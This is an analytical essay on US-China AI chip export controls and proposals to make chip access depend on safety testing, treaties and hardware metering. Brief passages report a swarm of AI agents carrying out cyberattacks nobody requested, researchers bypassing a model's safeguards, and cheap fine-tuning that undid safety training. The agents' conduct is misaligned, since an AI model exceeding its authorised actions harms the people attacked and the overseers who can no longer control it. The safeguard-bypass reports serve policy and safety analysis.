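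But the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies want different things. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies "once again" not to buy Nvidia chips, which suggests that companies still wanted them. Companies also rented American chips abroad on a large scale, as became clear when cloud providers lost business after the November rule. The H200 is an older design and comes with intrusive terms, while customers abroad could often rent newer chips without those terms. So the low number of H200 orders mostly shows that Beijing will accept slower progress to build its own industry.

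China's chip industry is still well behind. Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, but China's lack of EUV machines and small share of the world's AI computing power support his view. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls, also argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and credits export controls with part of it.

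Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Qi writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making the gap look small, but JPMorgan also judged that open-weight models released that summer, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to the American frontier. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released.

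Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from such evidence. The London institute gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint:

- Smugglers can move chips through third countries, and the trade is growing.
- Developers can improve models through better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, without more computing power.
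- The economic benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely people use it, and smaller models often suffice for that.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted chips already in China supports the first point, and the small gap between American and Chinese models supports the second. Computing power still matters, however. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and an American developer can use the same improved algorithms on many more chips. The third point matters less for safety, because the models that governments fear most, such as those that can break into well-defended networks, have so far been among the largest.

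Chatham House recommends adding to chip controls, for example by limiting what users can ask powerful models to do and checking who accesses them through the cloud. These measures would make evasion harder, but Chatham House notes that they work only while Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

Beijing still makes concessions in return for relief on other parts of the supply chain, as it did in the mineral truce, and it condemned the MATCH Act. It would therefore be far more interested in an offer of chipmaking machines or Nvidia's newest chips than in one of H200s.

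### Trading the controls for a joint regime

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would accept the kind of exchange that Singer rejects. The United States would give up its chip controls and set up a joint regime for AI with China.

The best argument for this is that the controls are a wasting asset. If China will make good chips in ten years anyway, the United States can get something for lifting the controls now and nothing for lifting them then. But the faster the controls lose their effect, the less China will give up to end them. China should accept limits on its AI only when

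r × V > C

where V is the value to Beijing of the chips it would gain, r is the chance that Washington keeps supplying them, and C is the cost of the limits. If V were $20 billion, r were 0.5 and C were $8 billion, the deal would be worth $10 billion to Beijing and it would agree. If Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, V might be only $10 billion. The deal would then be worth $5 billion, and Beijing would refuse.

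Beijing has good reason to think r is low. Washington has repeatedly changed its terms for chip sales to China since 2022, and a later president or Congress could cancel any deal.

Washington would have the opposite worry, that China would take the chips and ignore the limits. Suppose China promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations without outside tests. On the figures given earlier, a run of that size takes about 84 million hours of H100 time. Spread over 90 days, it needs

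84,000,000 ÷ (90 × 24) ≈ 39,000 chips

and about 55 megawatts of power. The H200 does about as many operations a second as the H100, so the 900,000 H200s that the January 2026 rule would allow could handle 23 such runs at once. A satellite can photograph a 55-megawatt data centre. It can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A promise to slow down would be even harder to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document". Leicht and Singer note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that even American companies have not agreed on what a slower pace would mean. The term could refer to a model's abilities, or to how much computing power a company uses for research rather than for serving customers. They call the science of verification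 "nascent", so q, the chance of detecting a breach, is low for now. The next section covers methods that might raise it.

China would also gain an advantage over time, as it does under the H200 terms, because it keeps the chips once it has them. Small deliveries would reduce this advantage but make the offer less attractive to Beijing.

Singer says little about why the United States should refuse to trade chips for China's cooperation on safety, and mainly argues that it no longer needs to. In 2024 only the American side wanted to talk about extreme risks. Since then, Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. If China now fears the same disasters, it will work to prevent them for its own sake. Singer would have the two countries start with how to test models, without either side revealing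 the specialist biology knowledge or the prompts it uses in those tests.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander go further and would keep export controls off the agenda. They blame the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between delegations, which let political and trade disputes take over. They want regular exchanges between technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and faulty AI that damages infrastructure. Under their proposal, neither side would adopt a safety measure in exchange for a concession. They specifically warn against offering China better chips in return for limits on its open-source models.

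China's leaders also don't want Washington to use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. China's developers release most of their models for anyone to download, so they would see pressure on open models as an attempt to make Chinese companies less competitive.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who commented on the MATCH Act, also wants to keep the two subjects apart but expects more from the talks. He wants tighter chip controls and a safety agreement that would probably limit Chinese AI development and modestly limit American AI. He argues that tighter controls would not stop China from cooperating. The Shenzhen understanding, reached in the same week as the new rule on rented chips, gives his argument limited support.

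Sharing testing methods and keeping humans in charge of missiles are modest steps, because each country can take them without falling behind the other. But while each country might want both to slow down, it would still rather have the other do it alone, so good information about the risk may not be enough to persuade either. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit and would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two countries trust each other more.

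Chips and AI safety are also hard to keep separate in practice. The September preparations covered AI and tariffs in the same meeting, and Bessent, who led the American side, has discussed trade, chips and AI safety in a single interview. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) expected any agreement to be narrow, and the September summit bore that out.

### Slowing down while withholding chips

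On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

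Amodei also wants the American companies' slowdown to be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, according to passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If the companies slowed down for longer than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead without taking the same precautions, and China could dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he asks Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In an essay that June, he had already described chip controls as one of several measures that were not enough by themselves.

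The argument is consistent. If safety work needs time and China's progress limits that time, then holding China back gives safety work more of it. Denying China chips would therefore serve safety even if the denial set no safety condition.

If American models are six months ahead, American companies can slow down by six months in total before losing their lead. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but the evidence about models suggests the lead is probably shorter than that. To get that much time, either the chip controls would have to widen the lead or China would have to slow down too.

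Lifland (2026) makes a similar objection for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

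Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei asked for restrictions to hold China back while accepting that a slowdown would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In an interview with Qi, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, since each wants the others to do it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, condemned "fear-mongering".

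The ministry was wrong to treat the essay as evidence of American policy. Trump had no interest in a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on the day of Guo's remarks he wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But Xiang's objection is sound. If Washington withholds chips whatever China does, China's only reason to slow down would be fear of the technology.

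Leicht and Singer think Beijing's reaction reflected its rivalry with Washington, and that its position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably agree on a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons for terrorism. Neither a change in Beijing's position nor such a treaty would require an offer of chips.

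### Throttling as a threat

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, as Amodei's version would. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get a slowdown that binds both countries. Washington would give up the throttling once both sides agreed to slow down.

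This is the only one of these proposals that uses leverage in the full sense, because it combines a demand China could meet with a penalty if it refuses. The demand would also be a safety condition, because it concerns how fast each side builds AI.

But the United States can only threaten to withhold what China can still get. Washington already bans sales of its best chips to China and has restricted rented access. It could stop H200 sales, but that would do China little harm while it is ordering so few. Cutting off more chipmaking machines would hurt much more, but the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and the MATCH Act could take the decision away from the president.

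Washington could also offer to lift the controls it already has. Goldstein and Salib's bargain would then look much like chips for safety, and it would be just as hard to check what China trains. It would have one advantage over Mallaby's version, which is that Washington could make the status quo steadily worse for China until the two sides agreed.

China can also make things worse for the United States by ending the mineral truce. Hufbauer and colleagues found that economic pressure on an antagonist seldom succeeds.

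A mutual slowdown would require the United States to slow down too, and in December 2026 its government does not want to. Trump has dismissed guardrails, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A U.S. threat to limit China's chip supply until it accepts a mutual slowdown would therefore not be believable.

Lifland would therefore reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. The United States would try to slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Pausing first would answer Ma's charge that Americans only want others to stop. But it would also use up some of the American lead before China had promised anything, and Trump is even less likely to agree to it.

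Some American advocates of a deal think Washington is in a strong position. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues this in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, but he also describes a conversation in Beijing that shows how a Chinese negotiator might see such a deal. When Beall remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up their nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

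## Designs for making access to AI inputs depend on safety

Trade throttling would put pressure only on China. Other proposals would set standing terms for every buyer of AI chips, so that a country could secure its supply by meeting them. No government has adopted any of these designs, which differ mainly in what suppliers would withhold and what a buyer would have to do to get it.

| Design | What members would withhold | From whom | Test for access | Who checks |
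| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified countries | AI chips, and access to members' markets | Countries without a certificate | Safety rules that meet a minimum standard, and the means to enforce them | A new international organisation |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large quantities of the best AI chips | Countries that break international safeguards | National rules for the largest models | A new international agency |
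| Treaty to halt superintelligence | AI chips and the machines that make them | Countries outside the treaty | Joining, which caps the size of training runs | Inspectors and members' intelligence services |
| Security-feature caps | Sales of more than 200 chips a year without a licence | Companies in less trusted countries | Chips with approved security features | BIS |
| Middle-power treaty | AI hardware and software, and access to members' markets | Countries outside the treaty | Joining, which bars the most dangerous research | Members acting together |
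| Middle-power pool | Lithography machines, memory, chipmaking tools, energy | The United States | Giving members its leading AI models | Nobody named |

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had written minimum safety standards into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme would not cover military AI.

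The proposal borrows from aviation and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. The task force reviews a country's laws, grades the country on 11 results its system should achieve, and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. If Norland passed a testing law and never enforced it, grading it on results would reveal the lack of enforcement.

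National regulators would deal with the AI companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see the companies' models. That should reassure countries with leading developers, which worry that other states would use inspections to learn trade secrets.

Each supplier would normally prefer that others bear the cost of refusing a sale. The best idea in Trager and colleagues' proposal is to let a country keep its certificate only if its own law restricts trade with uncertified countries. If South Korea kept selling memory to an uncertified Norland, it would risk its own access to every certified market. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members worked similarly. The pressure would be weak while few large markets were members, and the scheme can't start until governments agree on minimum standards.

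### An agreement among chip suppliers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws on the nuclear arrangements. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check countries' compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could buy them again. Since the condition would apply to a country's whole system for regulating large models, it resembles full-scope nuclear safeguards more than the early inspections of imported goods.

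Belfield argues that making access depend on safety would suit chips better than it suits nuclear goods. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three companies. The agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and would cover less than 1% of high-end chips. Buyers also couldn't avoid it by stockpiling, because a chip falls behind newer ones within a few years.

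The agreement would develop in steps. Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and record its sales in a register, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then check samples of the chips, and manufacturers would add security features to the hardware. Suppliers would tie sales to safety only in the last step. The earlier steps all serve security, so governments could complete them and never add the safety condition.

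In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of new American data centres until the country has strong AI safeguards. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. That would put a written safety condition on chips, which no American rule has done. But few countries, if any, would meet all three requirements at first, so the ban would initially cover nearly every country. According to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

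### A treaty to stop development

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

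Under MIRI's proposed treaty, members would have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to countries outside the treaty would be refused by default. The treaty would also offer members access to supervised computing clusters for socially useful work, which would give poorer countries a reason to join.

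Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. A 100,000-chip data centre running at a third of its top speed could reach 10²⁴ in about eight hours. Sites of that size are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Sites with fewer than 100 chips are difficult to find.

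The draft treaty imposes a safety condition in the strict sense, since it limits how members build AI. But the limit applies to the size of a training run, so a harmless model above it would be as illegal as a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

### Pooling the chokepoints of smaller powers

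Most of these designs need Washington's support. Some writers have asked whether the countries that supply the United States could act without it.

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* suggests that one country alone could not make access to AI inputs depend on safety. The paper draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks over selling ASML's DUV machines to China. The United States could have extended its own licensing to those machines at any time, and officials said it held back mainly to protect its alliances. None of the American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

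Dylan concludes that a smaller power must control an input that a larger power can't replace, lose less from a cut-off than the larger power does, and be able to withstand escalation. The Netherlands meets only the first condition. ASML makes its EUV machines under an American government licence and with American parts, so a Dutch embargo could destroy ASML's own business.

A group of countries would be harder to punish than a single country. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (online by December 2025) describes a treaty that would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of the world's population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both thresholds. Members would withhold AI hardware and software from outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed limits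 on dangerous research, all members would impose the same penalties at once, up to complete economic isolation, so that any retaliation would fall on all of them. The plan also includes the possibility of force in extreme cases. But the EU and India would hold only one of the main chip chokepoints, ASML, and would need South Korea, Japan or Taiwan to join to hurt American developers quickly.

In response to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, guywj's *The Future's Not Set* proposes that allies pool ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy to bargain for access to the best American models, rather than for safety tests. guywj offers this as a cheaper first step than a $500 billion joint project to build such models, but admits that Washington might pick off the members one by one. A government can more easily defend a demand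 for access to voters worried about losing a service they use, but a coalition that used its leverage to get access would have less left for safety. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that these countries pool their capabilities in industrial AI, in areas such as transport and health care, to reduce their dependence.

### What a chip can report

All the schemes that withhold chips need a way to find out what happens to chips after they are sold. Hardware features could help with three things.

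- **Location.** A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't make it look closer without stealing the key.
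- **Amount of use.** The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest type of meter for a hostile owner to defeat.
- **Limits.** A chip could need a digital licence that runs down as it works, and slow down or stop when the licence runs out. The exporter could also restrict how fast chips exchange data, so that buyers could not join them into a large training cluster.

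Location checks can run on existing advanced chips. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Ansari warns that suppliers may lose their control of chipmaking over about the same period, so fewer buyers might have to accept the meters by the time they arrive. CNAS says that commercial security features generally can't withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

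*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed using export rules to speed up work on chip security features. Burga wrote it before BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. The proposal would have cut the rule's licence-free allowance for companies in less trusted countries from about 1,700 H100s a year to 200, and restored the higher figure for chips with certified security features. Chipmakers would have had to prove that the features worked, and BIS could have withdrawn the certificate if someone broke them.

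BIS set a precedent in 2016 when it exempted strongly encrypted data from certain export rules, and the major American cloud companies now sell services that meet its encryption standard. Although the Diffusion Rule is gone, BIS could still offer looser rules in return for stronger security to buyers in the Gulf, who have needed licences since 2023.

These features would support a security condition, but they would not show whether a company had tested its model. If two companies in the same country each trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and one tested it for months while the other released it the same day, their chips would report the same location and amount of use. Software can often distinguish training from other work, with 95% accuracy in one set of trials that Ansari describes, but nobody has shown that it works against a customer who is trying to fool it. Somebody has to test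 a model to learn whether it is dangerous. Hardware could then help enforce the result. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it, and engineers could perhaps build a similar lock for models that have not passed their tests.

### A licence for 100,000 chips

Suppose a company in Norland orders 100,000 H100s. They would cost about $3 billion, draw about 140 megawatts and complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 35 days. Norland is on the list of countries that need an American licence. BIS grants one on the following terms:

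- The company must report any planned training run above 10²⁶ operations.
- It must give independent testers access to the finished model.
- It may not release the model, sell access to it or publish its weights until it passes.
- The chips will arrive in four batches of 25,000, and BIS can stop the remaining batches if the company breaks the terms.

BIS has no staff to test models, so another body has to. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, has the experience, but Norland might not want American officials examining its most valuable software. Norland could set up its own testing institute instead. CAISI could assess that institute, much as the FAA assesses foreign aviation regulators, and repeat a sample of its tests.

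The licence must also define failure in advance. Testers might fail a model if it helps people without scientific training to plan a biological attack much better than a search engine does, or if the testers can get round its safeguards within 100 hours. As in Belfield's plan for domestic regulation, a company whose model failed would keep its licence, add safeguards or retrain the model, and try again, and only releasing a model that had not passed would breach the licence.

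Passing the test would show only that the testers found nothing serious. Claude Fable 5 passed a government test before Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should examine the model with its safeguards removed, because users will be able to remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training.

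BIS would easily catch a company that sold a model to the public without the testers' approval, because the sale couldn't be kept secret and the testers would know they hadn't approved the model. So q, the chance of detection, is much higher than for a condition on how the company develops its models. But the company could still use an untested model internally, or have one stolen, without BIS noticing.

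Once today's chips were delivered, BIS would have little it could switch off, but it could still stop the remaining batches, spare parts and software support. Suppose each batch is worth $1 billion in profit to the company, the tests cost it $0.5 billion in delays, q is 0.8, and p, the chance that BIS carries out its threat, is 0.5. If the company skips the tests, its expected loss is q × p × L, where L is the value of the batches still to come.

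| Chips delivered | L | Expected loss from skipping the tests | Is it worth testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 50,000 | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| 75,000 | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
| 100,000 | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The condition stops working after the third batch, unless the company also wants the next generation of chips. If every chip needed a new digital licence each month, BIS could cut off the delivered chips too. L would stay near $4 billion, and the company would run the tests if it put the chance of a shutdown above about 16%. A monthly licence would expire before a 35-day training run finished, so BIS could stop a run that the company had not reported.

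The company might instead buy from a supplier that sets no terms, as India did when it needed reactor fuel. To match 100,000 H100s, the company would need about 286,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, going by their rated speed. Huawei probably could not spare that many soon, but it will be able to spare more each year. The company could also rent American chips in a country where the licence terms don't apply, so BIS would have to put the same condition on cloud companies.

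Suppliers can agree not to undercut one another, and several export-control groups have such a rule. The United States has also acted first and brought in its allies later. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* notes that the American chip-tool controls of October 2022 could have backfired disastrously if Japan and the Netherlands had sold China the tools that American firms no longer could, but both agreed to join within about three months. China, where Huawei is based, would not have the allies' reasons to help.

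### Objections

A supplier that can switch off chips to enforce a safety test can also switch them off in a dispute over digital taxes. President Trump's threat of August 2025 and the June 2026 order make this a reasonable fear, and a remote switch would make such threats far stronger. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an American security device with a built-in back door that let officials read private data, as the kind of design to avoid.

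One reply is to divide control. If the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands each held a key, and chips could be shut off only when two of them agreed, Washington could not act alone. The engineering is plausible, but Washington would have to give up a power it has used to win investment in the Gulf. Trager and colleagues would put countries with and without leading AI industries on the certifying body's board, which would protect Norland from an unfair verdict on its rules. However, they expect a certificate to be necessary but probably not sufficient for buying chips. If Norland could meet every term and still be refused chips on other grounds, it would have less reason to meet the terms.

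Conditions may also drive buyers elsewhere. Gomes argues that restrictions push demand towards unsupervised sources, such as smugglers, foreign cloud companies and open-weight models, unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. Belfield replied in 2024 that smuggling was small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own supply. Smuggling now looks larger than Belfield described, given SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted chips already in China. Still, a condition that buyers can meet gives them less reason to leave than a ban does, and supervised computing of the kind MIRI proposes would answer part of Gomes's objection.

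Better algorithms weaken the condition even if no buyer leaves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, and the Norland company could train it in 31 hours without reporting it. The threshold would have to fall every year, and the number of companies to check would grow. MIRI's researchers want to restrict research partly for this reason.

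There is also no agreed standard for a safe model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that tests can't find dangers that nobody has thought of, so governments should limit the size of training runs and use tests only to adjust the limit. A size limit is easier to check, but it doesn't show a buyer how to make a large model acceptable. Certifying regulators only partly avoids the problem, because the regulators still need a standard to enforce. Suppliers could start with a few dangers that governments already test for, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and add others as the tests improve. That would leave out the loss of human control over AI, which worries MIRI most.

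Buyers can also ask why they should accept terms that the supplier does not apply at home. Belfield's plan and the Sanders bill both begin with domestic rules, and MIRI's treaty would bind the United States and China first. American developers currently face state laws on safety plans and incident reports, but federal testing is voluntary, so BIS would be asking the Norland company for a test that no federal law requires of OpenAI. The EU's AI Act, which applies in the Netherlands, and South Korea's own law already require safety measures for the largest models. Both countries could ask the same of their customers without hypocrisy, but they have far less power to insist than the United States.
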